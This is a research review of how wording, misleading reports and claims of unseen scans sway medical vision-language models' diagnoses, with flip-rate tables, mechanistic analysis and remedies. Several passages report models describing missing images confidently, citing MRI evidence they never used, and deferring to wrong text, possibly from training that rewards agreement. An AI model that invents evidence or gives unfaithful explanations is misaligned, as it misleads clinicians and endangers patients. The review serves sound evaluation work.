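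The same five researchers had already found this pattern in older open models. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* used 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 retinal images from a glaucoma test. On the chest X-rays, the wrong text turned correct answers into errors in more than 60% of cases for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5. The study's formula for the negative flip rate divides by all cases, which probably explains why the newer paper's figures also fit that denominator. The models were also overconfident, and for LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2, the swap reversed the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

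Some records in the 2025 study gave no clear diagnosis, so the text didn't always supply the answer. Separate results for those records would best show whether models neglect the image when they need it, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Old reports and different templates

Restrepo and colleagues also placed up to five invented reports, written by GPT-5 and dated 3 to 12 months earlier, ahead of the current report and film. They covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. With all five, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma-1.5-4B's from 0.85 to 0.71. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 2 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.

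The paper calls these reports irrelevant, but an earlier chest X-ray is relevant to the current one. The invented reports were also all normal when the current film was abnormal, and all described some abnormality when it was normal. A model influenced even slightly by the general tone of the record would therefore lose accuracy every time. With real knee and wrist reports, which have little to do with the state of the lungs, the errors would go in both directions and partly cancel out. GPT-5 may also have been stable here only because it followed the current report, which was in the prompt too, instead of the old ones.

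The researchers then put the same task into four templates: a plain question, a role-play, a formal consultation request and a checklist. In the swap experiment, agreement across the templates (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75 for GPT-5, 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.39 for LLaVA 1.5. Janus-Pro, a small general-purpose model, had a kappa of 0.05, barely above chance. With the invented histories, the two strongest models reached about 0.95, while LLaVA 1.5 fell to 0.23.

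Qwen2-VL had the highest kappa in the swap experiment, at 0.80, but did no better than chance when given only the film. Its answers were stable because they were based on the text. The templates may not have been fully equivalent, because the role-play version seems to have told models to prioritize the film over the text, though this instruction made no meaningful difference to which source they followed.

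### Does a report reduce the effect of the image?

In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B 14 yes/no questions about each of 3,199 cases from the same Boston collection. They then replaced the film with another, usually from the same patient, and asked again. The new film changed 4.26% of the answers when the prompt included the report, compared with 20.94% when it didn't.

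A low rate of changed answers isn't necessarily bad, because according to the labels, the finding in question changed in only 21% of the 44,786 comparisons. A test with a slightly different prompt is more telling. When the report was present, the model changed its answer in 4.3% of the comparisons where the finding had changed and in 4.8% of those where it hadn't, so the few changes the film caused had no visible connection to the finding.

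The film still influenced the model's probabilities somewhat. Swapping it moved the log odds of "yes" against "no" by an average of 0.69 with the report and 2.31 without it. Most of the shifts were too small to cross the threshold.

The sentences that answer the question seem to be what matters in the report. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this with one question per case:

| Text in the prompt | Answers that changed with the film |
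|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4% |
| One sentence stating the answer | 3.1% |
| Standard clinical phrases | 7.1% |
| Neutral prose of the same length | 8.2% |
| No report | 10.3% |
| Report without the sentences about the finding | 11.6% |

When the researchers reversed the meaning of the relevant sentences, only 4.3% of the answers still matched the original label. A warning that the report might be wrong or might not describe the image had almost no effect.

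The model also scored higher with the report than with the film. Across all 14 questions, its balanced accuracy was 0.665 with the film alone, 0.770 with the report alone and 0.717 with both. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out that the drop from adding the film to the report doesn't show that the film misled the model. The labels come from the reports, so any correct disagreement with a report counts as an error.

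The report also reduced the film's effect in two other model families, but not for every finding. A new film changed MedGemma-27B's answers about atelectasis and support devices more often with the report than without it. Without the report, the model answered "yes" to these questions for nearly every film, so a new film rarely changed its answer.

### Accurate and misleading context for the same film

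Swap experiments only test wrong text. A model that ignored all text would do well on them but would be no use to a doctor who supplies a good history. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, therefore gave models both accurate and misleading context for each film. A radiologist confirmed the main finding on 240 chest X-rays and chose a plausible wrong finding for each. The researchers then added an accurate or misleading clinical indication (the reason for the examination), earlier report, draft report, earlier X-ray, or arrow on the film, making 2,522 test items in all.

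Ten models chose one of 12 labels for each item. Lee and colleagues looked only at films that a model had labelled correctly without any context, and counted how often the context made it switch to a wrong label. These are averages across the models:

| Added context | Switched, accurate version | Switched, misleading version | Misleading switches that landed on the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
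| Draft report | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the film | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The "accurate" column shows how often models change a correct answer when nothing in the prompt is meant to mislead them. For the clinical indication, that rate was already 31%, and the misleading version added only about 14 points. For the draft report, the misleading version added 65 points. Some switches in the accurate column may be reasonable, since nobody checked that each patient's real earlier report or X-ray pointed to exactly the same finding.

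The last column shows that when misleading text changed a model's answer, the new answer was usually the one the text suggested. This happened in 713 of 956 switches (74.6%), compared with 78 of 443 (17.6%) with misleading images or arrows. All ten models showed this difference. A random switch to one of the 11 other labels would match the suggestion 9% of the time.

It doesn't follow that models trust words more than pictures. A misleading report names the wrong finding, but a model has to recognise that finding in a misleading X-ray, and the models were poor at reading X-rays. Their accuracy from the film alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, with GPT-5.5 at 30.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 21.2%. If a model can't recognise an effusion on an earlier film, that film can't lead it to report one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the misleading images were recognisable on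 their own.

The low accuracy also makes the switch rates weaker evidence that context overrides the image. Llama 3.2 labelled 20 of the 240 films correctly, the number expected from guessing among 12 labels. If those 20 answers were lucky guesses, the context didn't override a real reading of the film. But the gap between text and images stayed about the same when the researchers left out models with less than 20% accuracy, so the weakest models don't explain it.

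Following the draft report is also easy to defend here, because GPT-5.5 was right about only 30.4% of the films by itself, and a model that weak should usually accept a draft from anyone competent. Its accuracy rose to 70.8% with an accurate draft and fell to 10.8% with a misleading one. Misleading drafts changed 77% of its correct answers, but only 41% when the researchers told it to prefer the image if the context disagreed with it. They didn't check whether it still benefited from accurate drafts under that instruction.

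The study's radiologist overruled the automatic label on 26 of the 240 films (10.8%). The two swap experiments used films from the same collection and the same kind of labels, but no radiologist checked those labels, so some model readings counted as errors may have been correct.

### Saying that a scan exists

A prompt can also mention evidence without supplying it. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) tested 12 open VLMs on people from two studies who had brain MRI scans for research. The models had to distinguish 701 people with active major depression from 1,071 healthy controls in the German study FOR2107, and 487 people with cognitive decline from 849 without it in the American study OASIS-3.

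The scans are weak evidence for either task. Earlier researchers searched through millions of machine-learning models on the German data, combining the scans with genetic and environmental information, and reached only 62% accuracy. The written clinical records were much more useful, even with giveaways such as mentions of suicidal thoughts removed.

Each model saw every participant under five conditions:

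1. the clinical record alone
2. the record, with a phrase in the instructions saying that MRI data were included, although they weren't
3. the record, the phrase and a picture of the person's scan
4. all of these plus measurements of brain regions in words
5. the same as condition 4, but with a photograph of a dog or a stylised drawing of a brain instead of the scan

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, changed the most when the researchers added the phrase. The counts below follow from its published precision (the share of its depression diagnoses that were correct) and sensitivity:

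| Condition | Depressed people identified (of 701) | Controls called depressed (of 1,071) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record alone | 58 | 0 | 0.153 |
| 2. MRI mentioned | 437 | 62 | 0.728 |
| 3. Scan added | 389 | 54 | 0.680 |
| 4. Measurements added | 592 | 345 | 0.723 |
| 5. Unrelated picture | 563 | 282 | 0.728 |

The phrase raised F1 by 0.58. Neither the real scan nor the measurements raised it further, and F1 was as high with the unrelated picture as with the scan. The phrase raised F1 in 10 of the 12 models on this task, but only slightly in the largest ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's F1, for example, rose from 0.828 to 0.844.

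Everyone in the study had been scanned, and the researchers added the phrase for all of them, so it carried no information about who was depressed.

### How a score can improve without better evidence

The phrase mainly lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's threshold for answering "depression". With the record alone, the model called almost everyone healthy, though all 58 people it called depressed were. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.9 with and without the phrase, while the criterion fell from about 2.4 to 0.6 when the phrase was added. The d′ for the record alone is uncertain because the model made no false alarms, so the calculation needs a correction. But the record evidently contained enough information to separate many patients from controls, and without the phrase the model's threshold was too high for this to show.

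The model's probabilities fit this explanation. When Vu and Balloccu added the phrase, the average probability of depression rose for both people with depression and healthy controls. If the phrase had only helped the model tell the two groups apart, the probability should have fallen for the controls.

Accuracy did rise from 64% to 82%, but the gain depended on the model having started with a badly placed threshold. A lower threshold could have produced much the same gain without mentioning a scan. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, also fell from 0.376 to 0.164 with the phrase alone, and slightly further, to 0.155, with the scan and measurements added. A model that is too sure everyone is healthy becomes better calibrated if something makes it less sure.

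F1 can rise even when a model becomes less accurate. On the cognitive decline task, the phrase raised Ministral-3-3B's F1 from 0.504 to 0.541 but lowered its accuracy from 72% to 54%. The published figures imply that the model identified about 170 more people with cognitive decline and wrongly diagnosed about 405 more people without it. F1 doesn't count healthy people correctly labeled healthy, so a program that labeled everyone in the depression study depressed would score 0.57, far above Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from the record alone.

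Pushing a model towards diagnosis does harm when its threshold for diagnosing was already reasonable. From the record alone, InternVL3.5-14B classified cognitive decline with 85% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 53 of 849 healthy people. With the phrase added, it wrongly flagged about 638, and its accuracy fell to 50%. Adding the phrase lowered F1 on this task for six of the 12 models and raised it for the other six.

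The phrase can have this effect even when it names the wrong kind of scan. When the prompt falsely said that functional MRI data were available, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 on depression was 0.702, nearly as high as with the original phrase. A sentence about the weather lowered it to 0.056. In a small test on 15 people with depression, the neutral phrase "Data is provided below" also raised the predicted probability. The model may be responding to any statement that results exist, not only to mentions of MRI, but 15 people are too few to say much about individual phrases.

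The mention of a scan also affected the models' explanations. Larger models cited the MRI even when their F1 barely changed. A clinical psychologist rated 48 explanations from Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 1 to 4 for faithfulness to the record. The average rating was about 2.1 with the record alone and 2.8 with the scan and measurements added. Explanations in both conditions contained unverifiable clinical details, so the higher ratings don't show that the model was using the scan.

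Vu and Balloccu then tried to train the habit out of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They built 17,202 pairs of answers from the cognitive decline data. The preferred answer in each pair was a correct one based on the record alone, and the rejected answer was any that mentioned MRI findings. Training of this kind makes a model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. They tested the result on the depression data:

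| Condition | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 0.153 | 0.459 |
| MRI mentioned | 0.728 | 0.496 |
| Scan and measurements added | 0.723 | 0.477 |

As intended, training made the model much less sensitive to the phrase, which now raised its F1 by only 0.04 instead of 0.58. The trained model also never mentioned MRI findings. But all three of its scores ended up below 0.57, the score of a program that calls everyone depressed, so it lost most of the benefit of the lower threshold.

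Vu and Balloccu offer two explanations. The model's good performance may have depended on the same internal process as its references to MRI, so that suppressing the references also hurt performance. Or the training may have changed only what the model writes, and removed a cue that happened to be useful. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, partly because the preferred answers were always both correct and free of MRI references. Training on pairs in which both answers were correct and only one mentioned the scan would avoid this problem.

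## Why does wording move the answer?

Four explanations are worth testing:

- The model gets little evidence from the image, so the text decides.
- The model has learned which answers usually follow which phrasings.
- Wording shifts the model's threshold for saying "yes".
- Training has rewarded the model for agreeing with people.

All four could be true at once, and the second could be the cause of the third. As a rough guide to how they fit together, think of the log odds of "yes" against "no" as a sum:

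log odds of "yes" = contribution of the image + contribution of the wording

A wording effect of 1 never changes the answer if an X-ray contributes +4 or −4, but it does if the X-ray contributes only +0.5 or −0.5 and the two have opposite signs.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured how far paraphrases move this quantity in MedGemma-4B. On 158 yes/no questions about chest X-rays from Boston, the average change was 1.63, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 84%. The flip rate was only 14.6%, so wording affects many more answers than it flips.

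### What happens without the image?

If weak visual evidence lets the wording decide, taking the image away should make answers less stable. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried this in PSF-Med, on questions about whether a finding was present. Flip rates here are per question:

| Model | Flip rate, real film | Flip rate, blank picture | Answers unchanged with a blank picture | Answers changed by another patient's film |
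|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 44.3% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 15.2% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-4B contradicted itself on 44% of questions even when it was given a blank picture, so that only the wording differed between paraphrases. Different phrasings therefore come with different default answers, and a real X-ray overrides many of them. This is the best evidence for the first two explanations together, but it comes from the version of the benchmark that still contained some doubtful paraphrases. Also, CheXagent, an open chest X-ray model, was about as unstable with the X-ray as without it.

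Results on mammograms are similar. Nam and colleagues found that rewording the question changed 5–20% of their four models' answers, with almost no net effect on accuracy. Shuffling the options and adding filler options changed 48–92%, mostly from one wrong answer to another. None of the models was more accurate than always choosing the most common category, so they had little visual evidence to keep their answers stable. But the gap between the two tests shows that a model with weak evidence is still more sensitive to some changes in the text than to others.

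Stronger models also answer without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. When the prompt included instructions that are common in evaluations, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

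The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing image, 200 times for each of five kinds of image, such as a chest X-ray or a skin photograph. It named a disease far more often than it said "normal" or declined. With yes/no questions, models seem to default to "no" instead. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three VLMs that normally use the image said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, refused to answer most of the questions when shown a cat because there was no chest in the picture. The models and tests differ, but a request for a diagnosis may presuppose disease in a way that "Is there an effusion?" does not.

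Asadi and colleagues report that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their benchmark accuracy without images. Guessing alone earns 20% on a five-option test, so these figures don't show that images contribute only 20–30% of what the models can do. They also state that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them, but their own counts contain exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions right without the images (32.2%) and 68.8% right with them, a gain of 36.6 percentage points.

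Wording affected accuracy even when the model had no image. GPT-5.1 became less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two ways of responding, a cautious one for guesses and another that draws on hidden patterns in the questions. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the model's answers and did not examine its internal workings.

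The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier VLM, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The text of the questions must therefore contain hidden patterns that predict the answers. The result doesn't show that ordinary VLMs exploit these patterns, since this model had been trained on more than 570,000 questions from the benchmark.

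### Swapping the film

What a model does with no image, or with a cat, mostly reveals its default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also replaced each chest X-ray with another patient's, which either had the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. They counted how many initially correct answers changed:

| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
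| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier that receives no text | 17.7% | 59.5% |

A perfect reader would change its answer 0% of the time when the label stayed the same and 100% of the time when it reversed. LLaVA-Med's answer was "yes" for every film. Mistral's answers varied with the film, but they changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed.

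The top three models kept about half of their correct answers when they should have reversed them. The simple classifier in the last row still kept 40.5%, even though it uses only image features and wording could not have influenced it. Most of the VLMs' failures to change could therefore come from reading X-rays poorly rather than from the text.

Another of their tests is easy to misread in the same way. Covering the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence changed only 20.5–27.7% of these three models' correct answers on a set of 100 films, but this doesn't prove that the models weren't using the region. Covering it changed 13.3% of one radiologist's correct answers and 38.4% of another's, because there is often evidence elsewhere on the film.

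The study also shows that a model can score well on some question sets without using the film. A text-only version of MedGemma-27B scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the VLMs. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on the part of the test where every finding was present. On a part that included films with and without the finding, its balanced accuracy was 49.5%, about chance. All three VLMs that used the film did better than the text-only model on questions that required the film.

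### The steadiest models can be the ones that ignore the film

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan counted "dangerous" cases, in which the answer survives both rewording and the removal of the image. These are five of their ten combinations of model and X-ray collection:

| Model | Films | Flip rate per question | "Dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | Spain | 1.5% | 98.5% |
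| MedGemma-4B, all layers retrained for consistency | Boston | 4.1% | 78.6% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers retrained | Boston | 20.4% | 58.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | Boston | 42.9% | 25.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | Spain | 81.7% | 9.1% |

LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, had the lowest flip rate, but none of its 732 answers on the Spanish films both stayed the same across rewordings and depended on the image. Its accuracy was 82.6%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 81% on the full Spanish set.

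Across all ten combinations, the correlation between the flip rate and the dangerous share was −0.89. Part of that follows from the definitions, because an answer that flips can't count as dangerous. The share of all answers that stayed the same without the image, whether or not they flipped, is a fairer measure. Its correlation with the flip rate, calculated from the published counts, is still about −0.83. However, this weakens to about −0.5 without the two most extreme combinations, and the Boston results come from fewer than 100 questions per model.

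The two MedGemma models in PSF-Med show the same trade-off, as the larger one was steadier but depended less on the film. It was also slightly more accurate, at 74.8% against 71.2% on films with verified labels, so guessing can't explain all of its greater steadiness. CheXagent doesn't fit the trade-off, because it changed its answers most often of the three even though they depended on the film less than MedGemma-4B's did.

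High confidence doesn't mean that a model used the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, the models were more confident in the dangerous answers than in unstable answers that depended on the image. Similarly, Lotfinia and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's original confidence averaged 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the marked region was covered, and 93.5% for those that didn't change. A hospital that discards low-confidence answers could discard the ones that depended on the image.

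### How much does a shifted threshold explain?

Several experiments described earlier are consistent with wording moving a model's threshold for reporting disease. Leading prompts raised both correct and false reports of disease, and Wienholt and colleagues found good rankings but badly placed cut-offs. *Represented but misread* showed that text can move a threshold. In that study, language models judged whether a text was written by AI, after a prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. The higher figure shifted the threshold in favour of answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under either prompt. The size of the shift in post-trained models also depended on how the prompt phrased the percentage.

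Thresholds matter less when a model can barely distinguish images that show a condition from those that don't. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* investigated why HuatuoGPT and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax in a public collection under the default prompt. In a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both models missed another 432 cases, including the 144 largest.

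On the films with pneumothorax in the first collection, Qwen's log odds of "yes" averaged −3.91. A typical paraphrase moved MedGemma-4B's log odds by 1.63, and a shift of that size would leave Qwen's average far below zero. That would explain why Qwen never answered "yes" under any of the four prompts, while HuatuoGPT, whose average was −1.10, reported a few cases under one of them.

Qwen's scores contain very little diagnostic information, although the paper argues that the information is there and the threshold is at fault. Qwen's AUROC was 0.586 and HuatuoGPT's was 0.641. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the best possible threshold would give accuracies of about 56% and 60% on this balanced set. Lingshu had an AUROC of 0.841 and an actual accuracy of 76.7%. Moving Qwen's threshold would produce some correct diagnoses and almost as many false alarms.

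### Does training reward agreement?

Companies usually finish training a model by rewarding replies that people, or models imitating their judgments, rate highly. If raters like to be agreed with, the model may learn to agree. This would explain why models adopt a wrong diagnosis that the prompt attributes to a specialist. It can't explain why answers change between neutral paraphrases, which contain no opinion to agree with, or why LLaVA denied both that certain films were normal and that the same films were abnormal.

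The most relevant evidence comes from *Represented but misread*, which compared models before and after post-training. By Bayes' rule, raising a base rate from 20% to 80% should raise the log odds by 2.8. When the percentage was stated one way, Gemma 3 4B's log odds shifted by 0.16 before post-training and by 5.61 after it. Five of the six model families went from giving the stated rate too little weight to giving it too much. MedGemma comes from the Gemma 3 family, so it may have inherited this tendency to overweight stated rates.

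A model that gives too much weight to a base rate in its prompt would probably do the same with a doctor's hunch, although a base rate isn't an opinion and overreacting to one isn't flattery. A direct test would compare one medical VLM before and after post-training, with both correct and incorrect opinions in the prompt. No such test appears to exist for medical images.

Asadi and colleagues propose a different fault in training. A VLM learns by predicting the words of the correct answer, so if the question makes that answer easy to guess, the model can succeed without learning to use the image. This explanation fits the text-only results well, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis and did not train models to test it.

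### Looking inside MedGemma

Researchers can examine a model's intermediate computations to find out what changes when its answer flips. At every layer, MedGemma-4B represents each position in the sequence as a list of 2,560 numbers, any one of which is usually meaningless alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list as a sum of recurring patterns, called features:

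list ≈ fixed offset + activation₁ × pattern₁ + activation₂ × pattern₂ + …

An activation is zero when the pattern is absent and grows as the pattern gets stronger. The autoencoder in PSF-Med is called "sparse" because it uses only about 77 of its 16,384 patterns for a typical position. It learns its patterns by being trained to rebuild the original lists accurately from as few patterns as possible. Researchers work out what a pattern might represent by checking which inputs activate it. Google had trained this autoencoder on ordinary Gemma, but Sadanandan and Behzadan confirmed that it could also rebuild MedGemma's lists almost perfectly.

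At layer 17 of 34, PSF-Med compared the two wordings in each of the 158 clear flips mentioned earlier. Feature 3818 was among the features that changed most. PSF-Med reports that its activation was 302–386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for "Can you see X?" The paper concludes that the feature is active for formal wording and goes with cautious answers, meaning more "no" answers.

A feature could change along with the answer without affecting it. Activation patching tests for this by altering the numbers partway through the computation and letting the remaining layers finish. Here the researchers removed only the feature's change between the two wordings:

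patched list = paraphrase's list − (paraphrase's activation − original's activation) × pattern

In one example, the original question was "Is there pleural effusion?" The feature's activation was 0, and the log odds of "yes" were +8.75. For the paraphrase "Is pleural fluid present?" the activation was 268 and the log odds were −0.625, a weak "no". Patching raised the log odds to +2.0, which changed the answer back to "yes". The patch recovered 2.625 of the 9.375 drop in log odds, or 28%.

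Patching recovered an average of 44.8% of the difference in log odds across all 158 flips and reversed 23 answers (15%). An answer reverses only if its log odds cross zero, so partial recovery often did not reverse the answer. In 43 flips, patching recovered less than a quarter of the difference.

In MedGemma-4B, part of the effect of wording passes through a feature that researchers can identify and remove. Removing it sometimes restores the first answer, which is causal evidence that the feature contributes to the shift. As a control, switching off another feature of similar strength had almost no effect on the flip rate. A second control, patching pairs whose answers hadn't flipped, is weaker evidence. It moved the log odds by only 0.03, but the feature rarely changes in such pairs, so there was little to remove.

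It is much less clear what the feature represents. In their companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan reject a simple split between formal and casual wording. They suggest that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about exclusion, because "Does this show pneumothorax?" produced an activation of 296 and questions about ruling out pneumothorax produced exactly zero. PSF-Med, however, gives 0–50 for "Does this show X?" Neither distinction fits the effusion example, where both questions ask about presence and the original is hardly casual.

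More than half of the average difference in log odds also remains unexplained, and the analysis covers one layer of one small model. The effect may start before layer 17, since retraining the first layers steadied the log odds more than retraining layers 15–19 did. The experiment does not show that the feature is a threshold, because the researchers did not compare sensitivity and specificity with and without it.

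### Can a model hold a better answer than the one it writes?

If wording interferes only at the last step, the right answer might still be present inside the model when it writes a wrong one. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, looked for it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers without changing the model. They used the numbers at the last position of the prompt and up to 1,000 questions with known answers.

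The probes did much better than the models' written answers. On a set of pathology questions, Gemma 3 4B wrote the correct answer 57.0% of the time, while a probe of the same model got 86.4%. Averaged over three question sets, Gemma 3 27B beat the 4B version by 12 points on written answers but by only 2.5 points with probes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting the knowledge out of the model.

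Their own control weakens that conclusion. They trained new probes for two models after replacing every image with a black one:

| Model and question set | Written answer, real image | Probe, real image | Probe, black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% |

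On VQA-RAD, a probe given no image was about as accurate as the models' written answers given the image. The probe must have learned from its labelled examples which answers tend to go with which questions, an advantage that a model without this training lacks. Adding the real image raised the probe's accuracy by 7 to 16 points, so there is a visual signal, but it is smaller than the headline gap suggests. The researchers didn't run this control on the pathology questions, where the gap was largest. After two models were trained on those questions, their written answers were as good as the probes'.

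In one result that bears directly on framing, moving the correct option from first place to last changed the accuracy of written answers from InternVL3-1B, a small general-purpose model, by 10.5 points, but the accuracy of a probe of its internal signal by only 2.1. Some of the effect of option order therefore seems to arise between the internal signal and the written reply.

Other evidence shows that information can be lost earlier. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put probes at every layer of 14 medical VLMs, using breast ultrasound, CT scans for COVID-19, and the Guangzhou children's chest X-rays that Li and Chong had used. The VLMs did worse than conventional image classifiers on all three. On the X-rays, the signal sometimes weakened steadily within the image encoder, before the model had combined the image with any text. In the language model, the signal dropped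 and recovered in some cases and kept fading in others. The written answer was sometimes less accurate than a probe of the last layer and occasionally more accurate.

The two studies gave their models different tasks. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that probes help most with simple visual matching, such as recognising an organ or the type of scan. Zhu and colleagues mostly tested for disease. A model can have a clear internal signal that an image is a CT scan but only a faint one that it shows an infection.

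*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* found both problems in the same models when it tested them on pneumothorax. On the films that radiologists had outlined, probes reached an AUROC of 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT, although neither model had reported a single case. The probes for Lingshu and MedGemma-4B, which did report cases, reached 0.851 and 0.891. By the same bell-curve arithmetic as before, an ideal threshold on the probe's output would give about 66% accuracy for Qwen and 77% for Lingshu. Qwen did not report some of what it had detected, but it had also detected less than Lingshu.

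## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

Researchers have gotten models to contradict themselves on 20% to 70% fewer questions by changing the prompt, switching off part of the model or retraining it. Most of these remedies slightly reduce accuracy, and a model that contradicts itself less isn't necessarily right more often.

### Asking the question the same way every time

Hospital software can standardise the wording by identifying the disease in the user's question and inserting it into a fixed sentence. For PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan used the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" Their program recognised 14 findings and their common synonyms, so it turned "Big heart?" into "Is cardiomegaly present in this chest radiograph?"

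They tried the template on MedGemma-4B, alone and together with switching off feature 3818, the feature inside the model that responds to wording. Flip rates here are per question, for 4,407 questions from Boston and 3,812 from Spain:

| Method | Boston, flip rate | Boston, accuracy | Spain, flip rate | Spain, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
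| Feature switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

A perfect template would have lowered the flip rate to zero, because it would turn every paraphrase into the same sentence, and a model running at temperature zero should answer the same sentence the same way each time. But 12% of questions matched none of the 14 findings, so the program left them unchanged, and it probably missed some synonyms in the others. The remaining flips therefore reflect gaps in the program more than the model's behavior.

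Such a program can also change the question's meaning. Its synonym list maps "collapsed lung" to pneumothorax, although some users will mean atelectasis. A program that only looks for disease names will also turn "Is there no effusion?" into "Is pleural effusion present?", so it has to reverse the answer.

Even a perfect template would only make the answers consistent. Suppose an X-ray contributes +0.5 to the log odds of "yes" and the template contributes −1. The model will answer "no" to every doctor, although the image favours "yes". If the doctors had worded the question themselves, some would have got a "yes", and they might have realised from the contradiction that the film was borderline. In a real example, from tests by Wienholt and colleagues, MedGemma-27B missed every normal film with the fixed prompt.

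The PSF-Med template may itself bias answers towards "no". "Is X present?" produced an activation of 280–340 in feature 3818, within the range that the researchers link to more "no" answers. A hospital that adopted this template might replace an erratic bias with a steady one towards "no". It could correct that bias with a new threshold, which would stay valid as long as the wording didn't change.

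### Asking in several ways

A hospital could also ask each question in several ways and average the scores. Averaging reduces the part of the effect that varies between wordings, but not any bias they share. Suppose the image again contributes +0.5 to the log odds of "yes", and three wordings contribute −1.5, −0.9 and 0. The log odds are then −1.0, −0.4 and +0.5, so two answers are "no" and one is "yes". The average is −0.3, which gives "no", although the image's contribution alone would give "yes".

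*PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging across wordings on nine models that match tissue slides to sentences but don't write answers. Pathologists had approved nine descriptions of each diagnosis, ranging from a single keyword to text in the style of a full pathology report. It averaged the lists of numbers that a model produced for the nine descriptions, then compared the accuracy with that of a single description picked at random.

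Averaging helped eight of the nine models on brain tumours but hurt seven of them on bowel polyps. On 499 lymph-node slides with four possible stages, it raised the accuracy of one model, MUSK, from 27% to 60% and lowered that of another, PathGen-CLIP, from 30% to 8%. Cheng and colleagues say averaging hurts a model when weaker wordings dilute its best ones.

MUSK's gain may not reflect better diagnosis either. Averaging may have made it name the most common stage more often. On the same slides, a model called CONCH was 63% accurate with one standard description, but its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. A model can get that combination by naming the most common stage nearly every time.

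A hospital could send a case to a person whenever different wordings produce different answers, instead of averaging those answers. The flip rate per question is then the extra workload, so every added wording sends more cases for review. Answers that stay the same across wordings could still be wrong.

Asking a question and its complement costs only one extra run. The two probabilities can be combined as follows:

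combined probability = ½ × (p(finding) + 1 − p(no finding))

If a model gives 70% for pneumonia and 60% for no pneumonia, the second answer implies a 40% chance of pneumonia, and the average of the two estimates is 55%. Averaging cancels a preference for the word "yes" or "no", which raises one estimate and lowers the other. It doesn't cancel a general reluctance to report disease. A large complement gap is also a reason to have a person look at the film, but this could create a lot of work with a model as inconsistent as LLaVA. Nobody appears to have tested averaging as a remedy on medical images.

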